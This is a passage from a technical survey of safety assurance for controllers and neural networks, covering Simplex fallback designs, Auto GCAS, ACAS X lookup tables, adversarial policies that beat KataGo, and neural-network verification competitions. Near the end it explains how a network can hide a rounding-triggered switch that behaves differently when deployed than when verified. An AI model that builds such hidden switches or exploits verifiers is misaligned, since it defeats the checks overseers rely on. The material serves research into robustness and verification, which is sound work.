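Checking less often makes the rule more restrictive. With one check per second, the cart could reach 3 m per second and travel 2.5 m before the next check, so the rule would have to trigger braking 7 m from the wall. Allowing for the worst slope is also restrictive, since it doubles the stopping distance. If the switching rule is based on a very cautious model, the main controller may hardly ever drive.

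Exhaustive analysis is still necessary, but it covers only the fallback controller and its surroundings instead of the whole system. Engineers can find a recoverable region with set propagation, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or a barrier certificate. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) combines analysis in advance with a short reachability computation at run time, which lets the main controller stay in charge for longer. Another approach is to verify the fallback controller on demand, only for the states that come up during a run.

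The environment can still make this analysis too large. Braking is a simple policy, but on a warehouse floor with nine other carts, whether it prevents a collision may depend on the positions and speeds of all nine. Engineers can avoid tracking every cart by assuming worst-case motion for each, but the recoverable region may then become too small to be useful.

The proof also assumes that the machine behaves like its model. If the brakes were worn, the recoverable region would be wrong, but the switching rule would stay the same. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore added a monitor that estimates how far the machine departs from its model and can also trigger the switch. Its fallback controller tolerates a limited class of physical faults.

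### Fifteen fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in late 2014, is a good test of this idea in service. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

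An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who blacks out in a hard turn is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. At 550 knots, an aircraft covers 3.4 km in the first 12 seconds.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. The recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, as Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the main controller, the manoeuvre is the fallback, and the recoverable region is the set of states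 from which the manoeuvre clears the ground. Unlike the main controller in a Simplex design, the pilot can override the system. Confidence in Auto GCAS rests largely on flight tests, which began in 2009, so its record is evidence for the switching rule but not for a proof.

The Aviationist reports that in 2022 the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots aboard the 12 F-16s. A "save" depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and EurAsian Times reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three F-22 cases. In one F-22 incident, the system took control 4,520 feet above the water, when the aircraft was flying at 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down. The aircraft lost another 2,790 feet before it levelled out.

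The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these ground collisions. The laboratory helped develop the system, and confirming its estimate would require a count of failures as well as saves.

Acting too early would also be a failure, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. One of the design requirements listed by Air Combat Command is that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The official tallies of saves don't include a rate of unnecessary activations. The US Navy and Marine Corps tested for such activations on a related system for older F/A-18s. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) describes a programme with 177 test points, which included 16 flights over desert and mountains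 to check for false activations. Sixteen flights can reveal a common fault but are too few to rule out rare ones.

In December 2020, an F-16 without the system crashed at night in Michigan, killing its disoriented pilot. The aircraft had an older function that warns the pilot to pull up, but it relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage, which can't measure height in extreme attitudes. Investigators concluded that the pilot would have received no warning from this function, according to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021).

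Their reconstruction also shows how much a recoverable region depends on the fallback manoeuvre. At one point the aircraft was 7,500 feet above sea level, diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots. An immediate 7g pull with the wings level would have used about 2,000 feet of altitude. A 4g pull, the most the pilot managed, would have used 3,500 to 4,000 feet, and the dive was still getting steeper.

It's unclear whether Auto GCAS would have saved this pilot. *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* (Air Force Research Laboratory) explains that the system relies on GPS and a terrain database, and the aircraft had no GPS signal. The manoeuvre also needs a working aircraft, so the system is little help if the engine fails, for example after a bird strike. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reports that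 an F-16 that crashed in September 2026 may have hit a bird.

Even so, more air forces are adopting the system. The US Navy will begin fitting it to its newer F/A-18s and their electronic-warfare variant, Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

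### Predictive monitors

Auto GCAS works because a few seconds of flight are easy to predict. A monitor for a more complicated system can also use a model to forecast violations. *Runtime Verification* (2026), lecture notes on the subject, defines a monitor that gives a verdict as soon as its observations and the model leave only one possible answer.

A monitor that has a model of the system can settle some liveness properties. In the faulty traffic controller from 1986, the car from the east could wait forever. A monitor without a model would remain inconclusive for as long as the car waited. With the model, it can report a violation as soon as the controller gets stuck, because no continuation in the model gives the car a green light.

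The forecast is only as reliable as the model. The table may also no longer be small, because building it now involves the system's states as well as the formula. This is easy for the traffic controller, which has 344 states, but the state explosion returns for a warehouse full of carts.

Other predictive monitors use a trained network to forecast the next few seconds and add a margin for error. *Conformal prediction* can set this margin without a model of the system. Suppose engineers record 99 runs, note the largest forecasting error in each, and use the 95th smallest of these errors as the margin. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so there is at least a 95% chance that it stays within the margin.

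This guarantee is an average over runs. If one run in 20 takes place on a wet floor, the forecast could be wrong on every wet run and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee no longer applies if conditions change, which can happen just because the monitor now makes the carts brake more often. Engineers would also need at least 999,999 recorded runs to get a useful margin with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded.

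## 2007 to 2016: storing the best action for every state

A run-time monitor needs only a small table, but a much larger one can hold the best action for every state of a system. A controller that uses such a table only has to look up the current state, and an engineer can check the controller by going through the entries one by one. Such tables helped to solve checkers in 2007, and engineers have since built them to keep aircraft from colliding.

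### Backward induction

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. *Backward induction* fills in the table from the end of the game:

- With 0 counters left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one.
- With 1 or 2, the player to move takes them all and wins.
- With 3, every move leaves 1 or 2, so the opponent wins.
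- With 4 or 5, the player can leave 3 and win.

A position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. The method doesn't need the game to have an obvious pattern. In chess and checkers, play can also repeat the same positions indefinitely, so the program applies the two rules until it can label no more positions. The remaining positions are draws, because neither player can force a win.

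### Value iteration

In an MDP, where actions can have random outcomes, each state gets an expected cost instead of a win or a loss. Suppose a cart at the warehouse door has to reach the loading bay. The road around the building always takes 2.8 minutes. The cart can also spend a minute driving into a crowded aisle, where each attempt to get through takes another minute and succeeds half the time.

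*Value iteration* starts with a cost of 0 everywhere and repeatedly updates every state *s* by the rule

*V*(*s*) ← min over actions *a* of [ cost(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s′*) ],

where P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The sum is the average cost that remains after the action. For the cart, in minutes, it goes like this:

| Round | From the aisle | From the door, by the aisle | From the door, by the road | Best action at the door |
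|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | aisle |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.8 | aisle |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.8 | aisle |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.75 | 2.8 | aisle |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 2.875 | 2.8 | road |

With more rounds, the computed time for the aisle route from the door approaches 3 minutes, so the road stays the better choice. A program that stopped after four rounds would have stored the wrong action.

Each round tries every action in every state, so the work grows with the number of states times the number of actions. The state explosion therefore applies here too.

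The update rule resembles the one for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but it uses the average outcome instead of the worst one. The resulting table may therefore contain actions that carry a small risk of disaster if the safer actions would give results that are too much worse the rest of the time.

### Chess endings

Board games are a good measure of how far tables can go, because their rules are exact and people have counted the positions. These are the numbers for endings with few pieces on the board:

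| Pieces | Chess positions | Checkers positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 6 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| 7 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹¹ |

In chess, each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for all seven-piece endings in 2018, as revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

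For eight pieces, only part of the table exists. Lichess' *Op1*, a post from February 2026, describes a set of 5 × 10¹⁴ positions that takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). The set covers 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. At the same storage per position, a full set would need roughly 5,000 terabytes, and Lichess does not expect one soon.

The makers could not choose the 1.3% freely, because an entry is only correct if the program knows the value of every position the next move can lead to. For a single ending, with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, this means computing up to 175 eight-piece endings, because a pawn that reaches the far side can become any of four pieces. Allowing only promotions to a queen cuts the number to 8, but makes some entries wrong.

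The published set avoids this problem by including only positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position, which the older tables already cover. Every other move stays within the set.

Even a perfect table is correct only for the version of the game it models. The new tables leave out castling and the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some positions listed as wins may therefore be draws in a tournament.

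### Checkers without the full table

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at the project's peak in 1992.

"Checkers Is Solved" (2007) used backward induction for all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. The rest of the proof searched forwards from the start of the game. To prove that Black can avoid losing, a program has to consider every move White might make, but it needs only one good reply to each, so it can ignore Black's other moves and everything that follows from them.

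This saving alone would not have been enough. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that a full search would involve about 10⁴² positions, and that needing only one answer for one side reduces this to about 10²¹. The forward search took only about 10¹⁴ steps because checkers players must capture whenever they can, so the number of pieces soon falls to ten, and from there the result can be looked up in the table. Together, the table and the search covered at most about one in four million of the game's positions.

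The result is a strategy that never loses from the starting position. Schaeffer and colleagues call this *weakly* solving the game, as opposed to *strongly* solving it, which would give the best move in every position. If the opponent makes a mistake, the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win. Similarly, if a controller's policy is fixed, a safety proof only needs to cover the states the controller can reach.

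Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time.

### Why no table can cover Go

A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white. That makes 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing the best move for every arrangement would require each atom to hold about 10⁹² entries.

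Even this table would be incomplete, because most versions of the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position. The legal moves therefore depend on the game's history, which a complete state has to include. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) proves that the game is complete for exponential space when the input includes a compact description of that history, which means the memory needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the size of the input. This result is about boards of any size, so the number of positions is the more direct obstacle on the usual board.

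Exact methods work on small parts of the Go board. A solver can ignore moves too far away to affect a particular group of stones and prove whether a player can save that group. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems solved this way.

### A table for avoiding collisions

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS follows a complicated set of hand-written rules. In the late 2000s, Lincoln Laboratory in the United States began working on a replacement, ACAS X, that looks up its advice in a table. The family now includes Xa for commercial planes, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*.

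*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the designers computed the table. They modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP with up to 10 million states, with a very large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for alerts and changes of direction. The program starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards in time, choosing the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each state. This took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table. In simulations, the system had a 47% lower risk of collision than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts.

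The system uses the table once a second:

1. It estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft from its sensors. Because the sensors are imprecise, the result is a list of possible states with weights.
2. It looks up the scores of all advisories for each of these states.
3. It averages the scores by weight and issues the advisory with the best average.

ACAS Xu also has a table for horizontal turns. It can report that there is no conflict, or advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of values on its grid:

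| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 41 |
| Direction to the other aircraft | 39 |
| Heading of the other aircraft, relative to one's own | 39 |
| Own speed | 12 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 12 |
| Time until the aircraft are too close in height | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

The grid has about 449 million points. The designers store it as five tables of 944 megabytes each, one for every previous advisory.

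All these variables except the last are continuous, so the designers had to decide where to put the grid points. A finer grid is more accurate but makes the table larger, so they placed the points close together only where small differences matter. In one version for airliners, the distance points are 50 feet apart up to 1,000 feet and 500 feet apart from there to 40,000, with two more at 100,000 and 200,000 feet. This takes 101 values. A spacing of 50 feet throughout would take 4,001 and make the table about 40 times as large.

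### Unsafe advice in the table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked a development version of the airliner table in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. For each advisory, they used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to work out a region of states in which following the advisory provably prevents a near collision (coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). They compared these regions with the table's advice at all 648 billion combinations of grid values. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

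Among the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15 billion where the advice failed the test although another advisory would have passed. Most of these are less alarming than they sound, because the table often begins with mild advice, or none, to avoid disturbing pilots, and strengthens it later if necessary. The researchers therefore ran a second test, which a state fails only if later advice might not be able to correct the first. Between 32 million and 899 million states failed, depending on how fast pilots react and how hard they manoeuvre. That is at most 0.14% of the grid. The test is cautious, so some of these states may be safe, and the count doesn't measure how often they occur in flight.

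But some of the advice was plainly bad. In one example, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and will meet in 20 seconds. The first, which receives the advice, is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The second is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot reacts, the first aircraft will climb 660 feet and the second will descend to 100 feet above the first's starting height, so they will pass 560 feet apart. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the first pilot levels off at once, the aircraft gains only about 70 feet, which leaves about 30 feet between the two. Later advice might still have prevented the collision. The designers had found the same fault in simulations and were already working on it.

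Even if every entry had passed, Jeannin and colleagues would not have called the system verified, because they checked nothing between the grid points. The airliner version fills these gaps by interpolation, which can select an advisory that is wrong at every nearby grid point. Suppose the scores at two neighbouring points are as follows:

| Advisory | Other aircraft slightly lower | Other aircraft slightly higher | Halfway between |
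|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Descend | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stay level | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both entries are right, but halfway between them the other aircraft is at the same height, and the system would advise staying level. Using the nearest grid point instead, as the table for horizontal turns does, avoids this error, but the advice is then for a slightly different situation from the real one.

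The table also depends on a model of pilots. In a simplified version, Kochenderfer and colleagues assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The optimal table then gives no warning in the last five seconds before a collision, because the modeled pilots would respond too late, although a faster pilot could still use the warning. The real table allows for a range of delays, but its advice is still optimized for the pilots in the model. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 after one crew followed TCAS and the other obeyed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS.

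The proofs of Jeannin and colleagues have similar limits. They assume that the pilot complies within a fixed time and that the other aircraft keeps flying straight. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later used a logic for games to verify collision avoidance systems.

### Compressing the table into a network

The table for horizontal turns was too large for the certified computers on board aircraft. Value iteration had produced hundreds of gigabytes of data, and removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly still left more than two gigabytes. A table under 120 megabytes would have been acceptable. In 2016, Kyle Julian and others proposed training a neural network to reproduce the scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018)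 gives a fuller account.

Julian and colleagues' network needed only 2.4 megabytes. Ordinary training made the scores accurate but often changed which advisory came first, because the best two scores are often very close. They therefore penalised errors more heavily when the errors made the best advisory look worse or another look better. This raised agreement with the table on turning advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%. Over the whole grid, the network chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of states. It was also 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, only one of which runs at a time.

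In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks performed about as well as the table. They had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table, and reversed their advice slightly more often.

Most states need no manoeuvre, so a network can score well on average even if it often errs in the states that do need one. Boniol and colleagues tested five small networks of this kind, which other researchers often use as a benchmark. The networks' output matched the table in 92–99% of the states where the table lists no conflict, but in only 57–70% of those where it lists a turn. The advice matters most in these states, although a different turn may still be safe.

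The networks also lose the main advantage of a table, that someone can check every entry. A network accepts any real numbers as input, so checking it at the grid points proves nothing about other inputs. Researchers have since proved some properties of these networks by other means. Boniol and colleagues found that several of those properties are false for the original tables, so either the tables are faulty or the properties do not describe what the designers wanted.

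The tables can also be compressed without a network. Boniol and colleagues converted each one into a binary decision diagram, a structure that circuit checkers had used since the 1990s. Because the advice is constant over large regions, the diagram can merge much of the table, and each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. The diagrams give the same advice as the tables at every grid point. Unlike the networks, they don't keep the scores, which the system needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

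### Beating Go programs that beat everyone else

No table can cover every position in Go, so a program has to estimate how good most positions are. The strongest programs now do this with neural networks. KataGo, the best freely available program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a network with a search through possible continuations, and by 2022 it was far better than any human player. Even a program that good might have serious weaknesses in positions it rarely encounters.

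Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. After blocking this tactic, they trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million.

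The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn its strategy and use it to beat several of the best programs without a computer's help. Millions of games of self-play had not exposed the weakness, because an opponent that chooses moves the way KataGo does would not normally play this way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

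| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

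The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, although the rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. All the other adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack.

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little compute, and KataGo's later versions never lost to the original adversary. But the training did not protect against rings of a slightly different size or shape, which people find no harder to defend against.

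## From 2017: proving properties of a neural network

The attacks on KataGo showed that a strong network can still have serious weaknesses. But a failed attack doesn't show that a network is safe, because the next one may succeed. To rule out every attack of some kind, we must prove that for every input *x* in a region *D*, the output *f*(*x*) satisfies a given condition. Such a proof concerns a single pass through the network, so it doesn't have to track a system over time. However, the inputs are real numbers, and even a small region contains infinitely many of them.

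Most of this work concerns networks of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number *z*, then outputs ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The unit is "off" when *z* is negative and "on" when it is positive. As long as no unit switches between off and on, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

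In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier called Reluplex and tried it on the 45 networks that replace the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

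The group wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a whole operating region, much like a requirement an engineer might write for any other controller.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and looks for values that violate the property. If an output value isn't the ReLU of its input value, the algorithm adjusts them, and it considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only when repeated adjustments fail.

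The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition still uses the ten properties. It checks four of them on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, for a total of 186 instances. In 2026, three verifiers settled every instance within the 116-second limit, many in about two seconds. The property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47, though several of the ten properties are also false for the original tables.

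### Robustness around test images

Nobody can write a property like this for a network that recognises cats, because no formula defines which pictures show a cat. Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead. They take a test image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the classification stays the same however the colour values change within a small range.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photos, one network classified 84% of the test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66% of them when each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

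If each of the 3,072 colour values in a photo of this size can take five levels, each proof covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ variants of the photo. But 10,000 test images and all their variants make up only about one in 10⁵²⁴⁷ of the images possible in this format. Most of the rest are noise, but they include nearly every photo anyone will take in future. The proofs would almost certainly not cover a second photo of the same cat taken from a step to the left.

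The regions in MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, come from tiny movements of a camera in a room, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A very small network shows how most current verifiers work. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two ReLUs, and the output ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

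*Bound propagation* pushes the whole input region through the network, layer by layer, as abstract interpretation does for programs. With intervals, each of the two units gets the bounds [0, 1], so their sum gets [0, 2]. These bounds are too loose to settle the question, because the true range of the sum is [0, 1]. The two units are never on together, but the intervals don't record that.

*Branch and bound* then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0 and the output lies in [0, 1]. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and the output again lies in [0, 1]. Both cases meet the specification, so the proof is complete. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't settle, and usually also searches for a counterexample.

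A unit is undecided if its sum *z* can be either positive or negative in the current region. Each undecided unit can be on or off, so *n* of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. In practice, many units are decided from the start, and the bounds often settle whether the property holds in a region long before every unit there is decided.

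Better bounds reduce the splitting. If *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

The right-hand side is the straight line that meets ReLU at both ends of the interval. In the example it gives ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these, *x* cancels and the output is at most 1, which proves the specification without any split. Any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes to get the tightest result. Other verifiers use zonotopes. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the weighted sums turn one zonotope exactly into another, so only the ReLUs make the bounds looser.

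The competition included a deliberately simple verifier, SuperSimple, that computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu statements, and 120 of the 121 true statements about networks that classify malware. Across the main track it proved 544 statements, while α,β-CROWN, which also splits, proved 1,982. This comparison slightly understates how often linear bounds suffice, because the makers of some benchmarks had removed the instances that simple bounds could prove.

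If a network has five inputs, a verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes. Halving the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so for images verifiers usually split on the units instead. The difficulty of the proof then depends more on the number of undecided units than on the function the network computes. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove even though the new network computes exactly the same function.

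### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Most computer scientists therefore expect every exact method to take exponential time on some networks.

Take a formula such as "(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and …", and let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. The network adds up two kinds of penalty:

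- For each variable *x*, it adds ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1). This is 0 if *x* is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.
- For each clause, it adds a term such as ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*). For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

The output can reach 0 only if the formula has a solution. Proving that the output always stays above 0 therefore means proving that the formula has no solution, and no one knows how to do that efficiently for all formulas.

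Without splitting, linear bounds can't prove that the total penalty is above 0 either. With *z* = 2*x* − 1, the upper line for ReLU(*z*) is *x*, so the lower bound on the first penalty is *x* − *x* = 0 everywhere. When all inputs are one half, every clause with three variables also has a penalty of 0.

The competition used a similar encoding for 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them solvable. Four verifiers got all 100 right. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and these formulas were evidently much easier than that.

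### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven of them on 25 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won. It won again in 2026, against twelve others. Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

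A correct proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, an incorrect answer scores −150, and no answer scores 0. The organisers rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally. Most benchmarks allow about six hours or less in total for all their instances.

The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 59% of them, refuted 35% and left 6% unsolved:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
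|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Digits and small photos, short time limit | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Small photos, 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photo networks trained for provable robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detection | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Generated road images | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
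| Power grids | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Rooms seen by a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden counterexamples | 60 | 14 | 45 | 1 (wrong answer) |
| The 13 other benchmarks | 2,166 | 1,298 | 868 | 0 |

These shares depend heavily on how people chose the instances. One benchmark about sentences supplies 1,080 of the instances, and several photo benchmarks leave out the easy cases.

The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about it, which required the classification to stay the same under small changes, in some cases to a single pixel and in others to all 150,528 input values. Two other benchmarks had networks with almost 70 million parameters but few inputs. One network takes a distance and four other numbers, generates a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and estimates the distance from the picture. For small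 ranges of the five numbers, the estimate had to stay close to the requested distance. The other network has two inputs and one output, which had to stay on one side of a randomly chosen number.

Properties that cover an entire state space were tested on much smaller networks. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a network is a valid safety certificate for a control system, which requires it to be valid in every state within fixed limits. Its networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, and half of the certificates were invalid.

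### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT got 963 of the 1,080 sentence instances right and 86 wrong. Its total of −3,270 points counted as 0.

A wrong claim of safety is harder to catch, because the verifier loses points only if another verifier finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, tests many sample inputs and reports a property as true if the outputs stay well within the limits. Its developer describes these reports as unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proved instances. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 statements, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks, but the benchmark's makers had already removed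 most of the images for which they could find a counterexample, so there was little chance of catching a mistake. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

One benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and the third-placed verifier, PyRAT, found 7. A better remedy would be a certificate that a separate program can check, as the hardware competition already uses. The organisers name such certificates as a long-term goal.

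### Floating-point arithmetic

Even a correct proof usually doesn't cover the network as it actually runs, because verifiers analyse a function of real numbers, while a computer rounds after every operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. The order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the right answer. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

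Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Part of a network could compute 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴), which is 0 in exact arithmetic but 1 in single precision. It can then act as a switch that turns on different behaviour only when the network actually runs. Szász and colleagues built networks with switches that respond to the precision or the order of operations, and the networks misled every verifier tested. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

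An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch, and for most inputs rounding changes its outputs only slightly. Even a slight change matters when an output is very close to the limit, as happened in the 2026 competition in a benchmark of 50 instances about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34 of them, and two other verifiers each received credit for refuting 17, so verifiers earned points for opposite answers on at least one instance. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

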